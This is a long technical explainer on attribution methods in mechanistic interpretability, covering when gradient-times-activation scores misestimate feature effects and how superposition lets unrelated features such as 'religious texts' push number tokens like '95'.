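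## How does gradient times activation score a feature, and when is the score wrong?

An operand plot shows which sums activate a feature, but a feature can be active without affecting the answer. Gradient times activation estimates how much the feature affects the answer. If that estimate were badly wrong for "religious texts", the feature would be on the list because of a scoring error, and there would be no influence on 95 to explain.

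### An estimate of what ablation would do

Suppose the "religious texts" feature has an activation of a on the "=" sign of "36+59=". Let F(z) be the logit of "95" when a researcher sets that activation to z and reruns the later layers. The feature's exact contribution is the difference between the original run and a run without the feature:

contribution = F(a) − F(0)

Measuring this takes a separate run for every feature. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope of the output with respect to all the features at once. If the logit followed a straight line with slope F′(a) all the way down to zero, ablation would lower it by

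score = a × F′(a)

This is gradient times activation. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which looks for features behind hidden triggers, describes it as a first-order approximation to ablating a single feature. "First-order" means that the estimate uses the slope but ignores any change in the slope along the way. Taylor's theorem gives the part it leaves out:

F(a) − F(0) = a × F′(a) − ½ × a² × F″(a) + further terms

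F″(a) is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes at a. The score is exact if F is a straight line between 0 and a. If F is steeper at a than it is on average over that range, the score is too large, and if it is flatter, the score is too small. The first term the score leaves out contains a², so if the slope and curvature stay the same, doubling the activation doubles the score but quadruples this part of the error.

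A feature can be active on several tokens, and its total score is the sum over all of them. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, 548 pairs of a feature and a task had a non-negligible ablation score, and in 213 of them the feature was never active on the final token of the input. A researcher who looked only at the final token, such as an "=" sign, would miss these features because they affect the answer from earlier in the prompt.

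Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average slope across prompts can also give the wrong score. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one sum, where the slope is 1, and an activation of 0 on another, where the slope is −1. The average of the two scores is 2, but the average activation times the average slope is 0. Guo and colleagues found that the part this shortcut leaves out was larger than the part it captures for 17 to 52% of features.

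### A unit that ignores negative input

Many networks contain units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Suppose such a unit receives +4 from feature A and −3 from feature B. Its total input is 1, so its output and slope are both 1. If B supplies −5 instead, the total is −1, and both the output and the slope are 0.

| Input from A and B | Output | Feature | Score | Exact contribution |
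|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −3 | 1 | A | 4 | 1 |
| +4 and −3 | 1 | B | −3 | −3 |
| +4 and −5 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| +4 and −5 | 0 | B | 0 | −4 |

In the first case, A scores 4, but removing it only lowers the output from 1 to 0, because the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. If A were the "religious texts" feature, the list would show four times its real influence on this unit.

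In the second case, both features score 0 because the slope is 0 while the unit is off. That score is right for A, since the unit would stay off without it. It is wrong for B, which is holding the unit off. Removing B would let A's +4 through and change the output by 4.

Language models mostly use smoother units, so the score's errors are less abrupt. The score still overestimates a feature's effect when the slope at the current activation is steeper than along the rest of the path, and underestimates it when the slope is flatter.

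### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a raw value for each token, and a softmax turns these values into weights that sum to 1. Once one token has nearly all the weight, the softmax is saturated, which means that raising that token's raw value further barely changes the weights.

Suppose a head divides its attention between "36" and "+", and a feature adds 8 to the raw value of "36". Without the feature, the two tokens' raw values would be equal, and the weight on "36" would be 0.5. With it, the weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + 1), or 0.9997, so the feature contributes about 0.5. But the slope of the weight at this point is only 0.00034, so the score is 8 × 0.00034, or 0.0027, which is nearly 190 times too small.

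This could easily hide a feature that matters for addition. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two numbers to the last token, and a feature that makes one of those heads attend to "36" might be essential yet score almost zero. Attention can also make scores too large, though this error is milder. For example, if a feature adds 3 to a raw value that would otherwise be 3 lower than its competitor's, the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The feature contributes 0.45 but scores 0.75.

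Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many causes that saturation had hidden in Pythia-12B. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the attention heads takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

They also found causes that the score missed because their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on a logit is +5 and its effect through later layers is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the total becomes 0.05, a tenth of the real effect. If it underestimates that part by 10%, the total becomes 0.95, nearly double the real effect, so cancellation can also inflate a score. To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the gradient once per layer with that layer's contribution switched off,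 and average the absolute values.

Even an exact ablation can miss some causes in attention. If two tokens carry the same information and a head loses access to one, the softmax shifts weight to the other, and the output may hardly change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this self-repair. The paper's method modifies the backward pass to estimate the effect of removing such tokens together rather than one at a time.

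### Normalisation layers

Before each attention and MLP step, and again before the model computes its logits, a normalisation layer divides the vector by its overall size, so every feature can affect every number.

Suppose the final vector has only two dimensions, (3, 4), and the logit of "95" is the first entry divided by the vector's length. The length is 5, so the logit is 0.6. A feature that supplied the 4 adds nothing in the direction of "95", but without it the vector would be (3, 0), with a length of 3, and the logit would rise to 1. The feature's exact contribution is therefore −0.4, and its score of −0.38 is close. If the feature had supplied 12 instead, its contribution would be −0.76 but its score only −0.23.

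The division shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so a feature that only makes the vector longer lowers the probability of 95 but can't make another answer more likely than 95. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, one feature usually accounts for a small part of the length, so the effect should be small too.

Doubling the whole final vector would leave the logits unchanged, so the scores of everything that makes up the vector must add up to zero. In the example, whatever supplied the 3 gets +0.38 and the other feature gets −0.38. An attribution list ranked by absolute score will therefore include features that do nothing except lengthen the vector. Treating the length as a constant removes them. Kramár and colleagues mention that Neel Nanda, who proposed this use of gradients, recommends doing so for large components.

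### The choice of target

So far the output has been the logit of one token. Researchers also use that token's log-probability or the difference between two logits, and for numbers this choice can affect whether a feature appears on the list.

Suppose Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time, is about to produce the "9" of 95. A feature has an activation of 3 and adds 0.5 per unit of activation to the logit of every digit. The ten digits together hold 98% of the probability. On the log-probability, the slope is the feature's effect on the chosen token minus its average effect on all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

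0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.01

| Target | Slope | Score | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "9" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| log-probability of "9" | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| logit of "9" minus logit of "8" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature could rank near the top when features are scored on the raw logit but be absent from the list when they are scored on the difference. A "religious texts" feature might behave this way if training had made it promote digits in general because verse references contain them.

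The score for the log-probability is less than half of the exact contribution. This is also due to saturation, this time in the output softmax, where the digits already hold almost all the probability.

A logit difference can be the better target for explaining a wrong answer, because it includes features that promote the rival answer. Kramár and colleagues point out that it also suits the gradient method, since it doesn't pass through the final softmax, but that the result depends on which rival the researcher picks. *LLM Forensics* uses the difference between French and English tokens to find features that switch a model's language. For a sum, comparing "95" with "85" would give a different list of features than comparing "95" with "94". Features for size would count more in the first comparison, and features for the last digit would count more in the second.

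Gradient times activation gives every feature a score of 0 when the target is a total measure of how much the predictions change from those of the unmodified model. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, this measure is at its minimum of zero in the unmodified model, so its gradient there is also zero.

A feature can also score high without its effect being specific to the chosen token. In the Pythia-410M test, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports a correlation of only 0.506 between the size of the score and the share of the probability change that fell on that token. Dividing the estimated effect by an estimate of how much the ablation would disturb the whole vocabulary raised the correlation to 0.935. This might be a way to separate, with little computation, features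 that favour 95 from features that change the model's predictions broadly.

### The choice of baseline

Setting a feature to zero is only one possible comparison. For a baseline activation of b, the score becomes

score = (a − b) × F′(a)

The same feature, with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.5 on the raw logit, scores 1.5 against a baseline of zero. If its average activation over many sums is 2.8, it scores 0.1 against that average. If its activation is also 3 on "36+51=", it scores 0 against that prompt, and patching in its activation from that prompt would likewise change nothing.

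When the baseline is another prompt, researchers usually call the method attribution patching, because it estimates the result of activation patching. A feature that is inactive on "36+59=" always scores 0 against a zero baseline. But if its activation is 2 on the other prompt, it can get a nonzero score against that prompt, which estimates how much its absence on "36+59=" matters.

The average has to come from suitable text. Most dictionary features are inactive on most tokens, so an average over ordinary web pages would be close to zero and give nearly the same list as a zero baseline. An average over sums would instead remove much of what all sums share.

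The baseline also affects accuracy, since the estimate tends to get worse as the change gets larger. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the typical error for GPT-2 on a task with people's names as 13.2% of the exact effect with a zero baseline and 4.9% with the activation from another prompt as the baseline. In Pythia-410M, however, the zero baseline gave the smaller error, 9.4% against 13.3%.

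### How large the errors are

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for connections between the parts of a four-layer model that had attention but no MLPs. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). In the outliers they examined, the estimates were too large because the slope was steepest at the original activation.

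The best-fitting line through their data had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That doesn't quite follow, because an R² of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, and with a correlation that weak, we would expect a slope of about 0.5 even if estimates and exact effects were equally large overall. A connection picked for its high score would still tend to have a smaller effect than estimated.

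Kramár and colleagues tested the gradient method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and judged it much more favorably. It found the most important neurons and attention heads with far less computation than any alternative they tried. However, they focused mainly on missed causes. They didn't measure how common false highs are, because they assumed that researchers would expose them by checking the highest-scoring components with activation patching.

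The size of the component seems to explain much of the disagreement. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured typical errors of about 4% for attention heads but 45% for the whole residual stream at one position. For neurons, the error was 35% when they changed the neuron's input and 4% when they changed its output. Changing the output skips the neuron's own threshold, where the slope can change a lot.

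The estimate is even more accurate for dictionary features. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 features at each of two layers, again on prompts with names. The correlation was at least 0.9996, so it is very unlikely that any of these features had a high score but hardly any effect. They excluded features with no measurable effect, which could include those whose scores most overstated their effects, but the cutoff was so low that they probably dropped few of these.

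Together with the earlier ablation tests by Guo and colleagues and in Pythia-410M, this is fairly strong evidence that scoring error is usually small for dictionary features in small models. The evidence is weaker for numbers, because only Guo and colleagues are known to have included arithmetic, and they didn't separately test features with odd labels, where errors may be more common.

The score is also unreliable for interventions much larger than ablation. When Guo and colleagues moved features by as much as their largest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4 to 24% of the pairs their discovery method picked, depending on the model. At five times that distance, it was off by more than half for 65 to 74% of the pairs. Gradient scores may therefore predict little about the effects of interventions as strong as the ones on Haiku.

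### Averaging the slope along the path

The error comes from using the slope at only one point, so one remedy is to measure it at several points between the baseline and a. Integrated gradients averages these slopes and multiplies the result by the total change from the baseline to a.

With +4 and −3, a researcher could measure the slope with A at 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.25 and A's score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is exact. With +4 and −5, the slope with respect to B is 1 over four fifths of the path from −5 to 0 and 0 over the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.8, and B's score is −5 × 0.8 = −4, which is also exact. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore describes the method as a solution to the problem of zero gradients.

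Integrated gradients gives the exact effect of each component if it uses enough points, but each point needs another backward pass. Running it separately for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, with ten points each, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU.

A common shortcut moves all the components together and needs only about ten passes in total. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes it as an improvement on a single gradient, and benchmark results support that. But the shortcut no longer estimates the effect of changing one component while the others stay the same. If components A and B both move to zero, A's score depends partly on the change in B.

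### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang instead correct the score with the curvature term from Taylor's theorem. For example, if the output were the square of the activation, a feature with an activation of 3 would have a slope of 6 and a score of 3 × 6 = 18, but its exact contribution would be 9. The curvature is 2, so the correction is ½ × 3² × 2 = 9, and subtracting it from 18 gives the exact contribution.

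Earlier fixes used the curvature of the component itself, but Zhang and Wang found that this had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network, because most of the error arises in later layers. The correction needs only the network's curvature in the direction of the change, which takes one extra backward pass to calculate. This avoids calculating the network's full table of curvatures, which would be impossible for a large model. The whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as the plain estimate.

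The models tested range from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The five-step version divides the path into five parts and corrects each one.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
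| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction helped a lot on the names task, except in Pythia-410M, where a single step overshot and doubled the error. It barely helped on facts. Integrated gradients with ten points also left errors of 32 to 64% on the factual tasks where Zhang and Wang could run it. This is strange because the method should approach the exact effect, and they don't explain it.

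With equal compute, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Its main advantage is that it works on larger models. The one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

The years task is the closest to arithmetic. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a later year. But Zhang and Wang replaced the token at position 3, which comes before the year in a sentence like this, with a random one. We therefore can't learn much from the results about how well the method scores components that handle the number itself. They report that the correction cut the error on this task in Gemma 2 2B from 7.4% to 0.6%, but according to a note under the same table, the task doesn't work with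 Gemma's tokenizer, so that result is best ignored.

The plain estimate can be much too small. For one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names, the estimate was 0.174, while the exact effect was 0.765, or 4.4 times as large. The head ranked 27th by estimated effect but seventh by exact effect. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original score as a warning sign. For this head the ratio was 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about one in six of all components did. The test covered attention heads and neurons, so the rate for dictionary features may be quite different.

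The correction works poorly with sharp thresholds. In the +4 and −3 example, the slope is constant on each side of the switch, so the curvature at the current activation is zero and a single step leaves A's score at 4. Five steps lower it to 1.6. Some dictionaries use sharp thresholds for their features, and Zhang and Wang leave measuring the resulting error to future work.

The method that addresses self-repair had mixed results in their comparison. For the five most important heads, it was less accurate than the plain estimate on 12 of 13 tasks. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, it reduced the typical error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The most influential heads may be a harder case, and the method wasn't designed to estimate the effect of each head on its own.

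### Correction from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. If exact measurements of a few components show that their scores are typically 0.02 too high, subtracting 0.02 from the other components' scores should bring most of them closer to their true values.

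The method allows 256 exact measurements per layer. Some are used on a sample drawn evenly from components with low, middling and high scores, and the sample's median error is used to correct the estimates for all unmeasured components. The rest are used on the components with the highest scores, whose exact effects replace their estimates.

They compared this with using the same computing time only to check the highest scores. On three language tasks, the method's average error was 17 to 26% lower for neurons in Gemma 2 9B, 11 to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons. The method took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer on Gemma and up to 6.5 seconds on Qwen3-32B.

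The sample used for the correction has to be representative. Calculating the correction from the high-scoring components that were checked anyway raised the error in eight of nine settings. High scores evidently have different errors from ordinary ones, which is a reason to check them directly.

The same idea can work across prompts, because a component's error often recurs. Using exact measurements from some factual prompts as a correction reduced the error in average effects on new factual prompts by 75 to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements are projected to save as much computation as they require after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%.

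These gains are of limited use to someone puzzled by one feature, because adding the same amount to every unmeasured score doesn't change the order of those scores. Both approaches also identified the ten most influential neurons almost perfectly, so checking the highest scores was already enough to find nearly all of them. None of the tasks involved arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues leave dictionary features to future work.

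### A benchmark with arithmetic

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes about 75,000 questions on adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" It tests only Llama 3.1 8B on these questions, because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits.

The benchmark tests how well a method finds the important parts of the model. A researcher uses the method to score all the connections between attention heads and MLPs, keeps those with the highest scores, and replaces the activity in the rest with activity from another prompt. The result is how far the reduced model's logit difference is from the full model's, averaged over different numbers of kept connections, so a perfect method would get 0.

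| Method on arithmetic | Distance from the full model |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 |
| Gradient scores, average baseline | 0.07 |
| Gradient scores, baseline from another prompt | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline from another prompt | 0.00 |

These are the best results on any of the benchmark's tasks. On hard science questions, plain gradient scores with the same baseline got 0.18. Taking the baseline from another prompt has a partly built-in advantage, because the test also replaces activity with values from another prompt. Scoring whole heads and MLPs instead of connections did worse, at 0.28, or 0.18 with integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues say this is because keeping a head or MLP means keeping all of its connections.

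The arithmetic result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every high score is right. A useless connection near the top of the list doesn't hurt the result, because keeping it doesn't change the answer. The result is also averaged over set sizes from no connections to all of them, so it mostly reflects large sets, and the few connections at the very top have little effect on it.

Exact measurements can also be inconclusive. On the names task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, connections chosen by exact activation patching got 0.49, while those chosen by gradient scores got 0.15. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

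### False highs and missing causes

A score that is too high is fairly easy to catch with a single ablation. If feature A scores 4 but removing it changes the output by only 1, the score was wrong. A cause with a low score is harder to find because it doesn't appear on the list of high-scoring features. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of low-scoring components, which can bound the size of a missed effect without testing every component.

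An unrelated feature with a correct score can also look important when the features that matter more are scored too low. In an invented example, a lookup feature contributes 5 to the logit of "95", a rough-size feature contributes 4, and a "religious texts" feature contributes 0.5. If saturation reduces the first two scores to 0.2 and 0.1, "religious texts" ranks first with an accurate score of 0.5. Ablating it would confirm that score. But 0.5 is a small part of the logit, so a researcher should check the size of a score as well as its rank.

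For a short sum, estimates may be unnecessary, because it is practical to ablate every active feature separately, even in a fairly large model. With about 235 active features per token, as in Haiku's largest dictionary, a seven-token prompt would have roughly 1,600, each requiring one short run. This would remove the error of the gradient approximation, although features that only matter in combination would still be easy to miss.

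## How does superposition let unrelated features push number tokens?

Suppose a researcher ablates a "religious texts" feature on the prompt "36+59=" and the logit of "95" really falls by 0.5. Interference from overlapping feature directions might explain this influence, but scoring error can't.

### Overlap between random directions

The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives Llama 3 8B as an example of a model in which some overlap is unavoidable. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but its vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own output vector.

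If these directions were random, two of them would typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016, the same as Garcia's count directions. A direction's squared overlaps with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and the square root of that is 1/64. The overlap would be as likely to be negative as positive, so a "religious texts" feature would push the logit of "95" up or down by about 1/64 as much as an equally strong feature that pointed straight at "95".

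Many features are active at once, though. Haiku's largest dictionary has about 235 on an average token. Their random pushes partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

√235 × 1/64 ≈ 0.24

Together, 235 unrelated features would typically push "95" about a quarter as hard as one feature aimed at it. The total would be larger in about one case in three, and at least twice as large in about one in twenty. This estimate is rough because it combines Haiku's feature count with Llama's width and treats all the features as equally active.

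The same features also push every other number, including the 1,000 that are single tokens in Llama 3 8B. Among 1,000 random directions, the one closest to a given feature would have an overlap with it of about 0.05, three times the typical size. Almost any feature would therefore seem to push one number unusually strongly, just by chance.

### How trained directions differ

Training changes these directions, but the typical size of the overlaps seems to stay about the same. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlaps between tokens' output vectors in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as it would be for random vectors. With 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, no arrangement could bring the typical overlap below 0.0154, compared with 0.0156 for random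 vectors.

However, the overlaps are less evenly spread than random ones. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, common features were close to the best possible arrangement, and rare features overlapped more. Tokens with similar meanings can also be unusually close. *LLaCO* (2026) tested how much random noise it takes to make a token's vector, in 4,096 dimensions, look more like another token's. Its formulas predicted the halfway point to within 2%, and accounting for a few tokens with similar meanings removed some of the remaining error.

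The combined figure of 0.24 is less reliable than the single-feature figure of 1/64, because it assumes the pushes have random signs. If the 235 features had an average bias of 0.002 each towards "95", that bias alone would add 0.47. Training could also make the pushes cancel more completely than random ones would.

There is some evidence that features lean towards others they often appear with. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often appeared together, such as "Christmas" and "December", got similar directions. In networks large enough to make the directions for the months nearly perpendicular, those for the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped and stayed in order. If language models do something similar, features for subjects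 full of numbers may lean towards some of those numbers.

### Connections that nobody intended

A virtual weight describes the direct connection between two features. The earlier feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and the later feature responds to activity along a vector of its own. The virtual weight is the dot product of the two:

virtual weight = (output vector of the source) · (input vector of the target)

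For a connection to a token, the token's output vector replaces the target's input vector. Multiplying the virtual weight by the source's activation gives the source's direct contribution on a particular prompt, ignoring normalisation.

Every feature has a virtual weight to every later feature and every token, whether or not the connection is useful. In their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game. Many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

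Too few dimensions make some of these connections unavoidable. Imagine 100 features that should each connect only to themselves, with a strength of 1. The ideal table of connections would have 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. If the features have to pass through 20 dimensions, no set of vectors can produce that table. With vectors of length 1, the squares of all 10,000 entries must add up to at least 100²/20, or 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries:

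√(400 / 9,900) ≈ 0.20

The unwanted connections are therefore typically at least a fifth as strong as the intended ones. A model can change which features they connect, but it can't remove them all without giving up some features.

Shi and colleagues explain that a virtual weight also includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with the two it connects. Suppose a feature for sums ending in 5 has a useful connection of strength 4 to "95", and a "religious texts" feature overlaps with it by 0.1. The "religious texts" feature then gets a connection of 0.4 to "95", even if nothing in the training text links religious texts to that number.

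### The same toy model, trained twice

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. The network had to reproduce its input, so the useful connections were known in advance.

They then trained a second network with a different random seed and compared each weight with its counterpart in the first. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weight between two features in one network didn't predict the weight between the same pair in the other. After longer training, the useful weights matched almost perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match.

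Separating the two kinds of connection by size is harder when the useful ones vary in strength. Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of useful connections. Its useful and unwanted connections overlapped in size, as they seem to in a real one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied. But the researchers couldn't find a version of it that stayed realistic when they trained it fully.

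Another variant is closer to the case of scripture and addition. It had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active together. Connections between the groups varied more in strength than connections within them, and some were very large and negative. Training does little to correct a connection that never affects the output. If scripture and addition features were never active together in training, a large connection between them could survive, and it might affect the output when an unusual prompt activated both.

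Olah and colleagues describe all this as informal and ask readers to have low confidence in it. The networks are tiny and the data are synthetic.

### From "IN" to "utions"

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later found interference in a model trained on real text. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, then replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Each pair of endpoints got its own weight, so the 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million connections.

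One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the capitalised titles of academic papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E", although none of its three main paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position most strongly promotes "Mrs", attention promotes "ely", and the MLP promotes "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because all three paths promote it to some extent.

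The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the connection can't be a learned association, and it makes the prediction worse whenever it affects one. It also can't be a dictionary artefact, because both ends are ordinary tokens and the path doesn't pass through the transcoder.

Large accidental connections are more likely in a model this small. Random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/16, four times the typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions. Among 4,096 random output vectors in 256 dimensions, the closest to "IN" would have an overlap of about 0.23. The example shows that interference weights occur in trained language models, but a wider model may have fewer that are this large relative to its useful connections.

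### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The connection to "utions" is large but has almost no effect, because other paths make that token very unlikely. Turner and colleagues therefore score each connection in two ways.

Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of weight w to a token's logit, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

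where s is the activation of the source and p is the token's probability. The average covers about 537 million tokens of text. The last part, p × (1 − p), is close to zero for tokens that are nearly impossible or nearly certain and largest when the probability is 50%. The effectiveness of "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest connections from "IN". When the researchers sorted by effectiveness instead of size, the top of the list consisted of plausible capitalised endings, with "T" first and "E" second.

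A connection's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is removed. If the loss falls instead, the connection was harmful. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

A connection can help in one context and hurt in another. Suppose a connection adds 0.2 to the logit of "85", which then has a probability of 30%. Removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.06 nats on a sum whose answer is 95, but raises it by 0.14 nats on a sum whose answer is 85. Turner and colleagues found such mixed effects even for connections that clearly helped on average, so they needed a lot of text to determine whether each connection helped or hurt on average.

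Connection size was a poor guide to either measure. A feature for Chinese text had large connections to the bytes that make up Chinese characters, as expected, but a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest connections to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranked the Arabic tokens lower, though harmful connections were still mixed in with helpful ones.

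Interference in this model is common but mostly weak. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective helpful connection of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a separate random sample of 7,765, about 48% were helpful on average and 40% harmful, but the total harm was only about a thirteenth of the total help.

### Removing most of the connections

Turner and colleagues then removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

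| Connections removed | Rise in loss | Effect on the typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats | 0.01% lower |
| 70% | 0.01 nats | 1% lower |
| 85% | 0.07 nats | 7% lower |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so a 1% drop from 50% gives 49.5%. Removing 99% of the connections left about as many as the original model has parameters and made the predictions much worse.

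Most of the connections a researcher could read from the weights thus have little effect on this model's behaviour on ordinary text. They could still matter for sums. Arithmetic is presumably a small part of the training text, so a connection that affected only sums could have a low average effectiveness and still change some answers. An average rise of 0.01 nats over all text could also include a much larger rise on a rare task.

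### Weighting connections by co-activation

Effectiveness and helpfulness are expensive to calculate for large models. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper filter based on whether two features tend to be active together. Its more refined version is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = virtual weight × average of (source × target) / average of (target)

Here "source" and "target" are the two features' activations, averaged over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active.

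In an invented example, a "religious texts" feature has a virtual weight of 0.8 to a feature for sums ending in 5, but the two are never active on the same token, so the TWERA is 0. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 has a virtual weight of 0.3 and a weighted average activation of 2, so its TWERA is 0.6 and it ranks higher. When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the connections of their game-name feature by TWERA, many unrelated concepts disappeared from the top, while sensible connections, such as one to "Ultimate frisbee", stayed.

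The filter has several weaknesses. If one feature switches another off, they are seldom active together, so an important inhibiting connection can get a score near zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that some tiny virtual weights got high scores because the features they connect were so often active together. And co-activation doesn't show that a connection is useful. Features for scripture and for digits are probably often active together on verse references, so an accidental connection between them could pass the filter.

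An attribution graph for one prompt excludes the easiest cases of interference, because a feature that isn't active on the prompt can't appear in the graph, however large its virtual weights are. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was a main reason for developing such graphs. But if "religious texts" is active on "36+59=", all its accidental connections to other active features and to output tokens take effect. The graph would show these effects accurately without marking them as accidental.

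Ameisen and colleagues also limited the analysis to features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums in their grid. Most of the connections between those features then made sense arithmetically. This is modest evidence that interference doesn't dominate addition in the models they studied, although they didn't measure whether the remaining connections changed any answers.

### Close competition between numbers

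Interference could plausibly matter for number tokens because several of them can be likely at once. By the effectiveness formula, a push of 0.2 on the logit of a rival digit with a probability of 40% has an effect of 0.0048 nats on that prompt. This is 24,000 times the effect of the same push on a token with a probability of 0.001%, such as a nonsensical word ending, which is 0.0000002 nats.

Nothing at the output filters out the small push either. Elhage and colleagues point out that units with a threshold can discard small amounts of interference inside a network. Logits have no such threshold. The softmax makes small pushes on implausible tokens unimportant, but small differences between likely tokens with similar logits still affect their probabilities.

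Only the difference between a feature's pushes on two numbers matters here, and that difference is smaller when the numbers' output vectors are similar. A random feature's overlaps with two perpendicular output vectors typically differ by √2/64, or 0.022. If the vectors for "95" and "85" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the typical difference is only 0.010.

Another invented example converts these figures to logits. Suppose a feature that pointed straight at "95" would add 10 to that token's logit. One unrelated feature of the same strength would typically change the gap between "95" and "85" by 0.10 to 0.22, enough to decide only a near tie. Together, 235 such features would change it by about 1.5 to 3.4, which could overturn a lead of 2.

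Chance overlap would rarely put one feature near the top of an attribution list, though. Among 235 random features, the one that overlaps most with "95" would change its logit by about 0.5, much less than a feature even half aligned with "95" would. A direct contribution of 2 would require an overlap of 0.2, which practically never happens by chance in 4,096 dimensions. A contribution that large would suggest another cause, such as a learned association, unless the feature was exceptionally active or later layers had amplified its effect.

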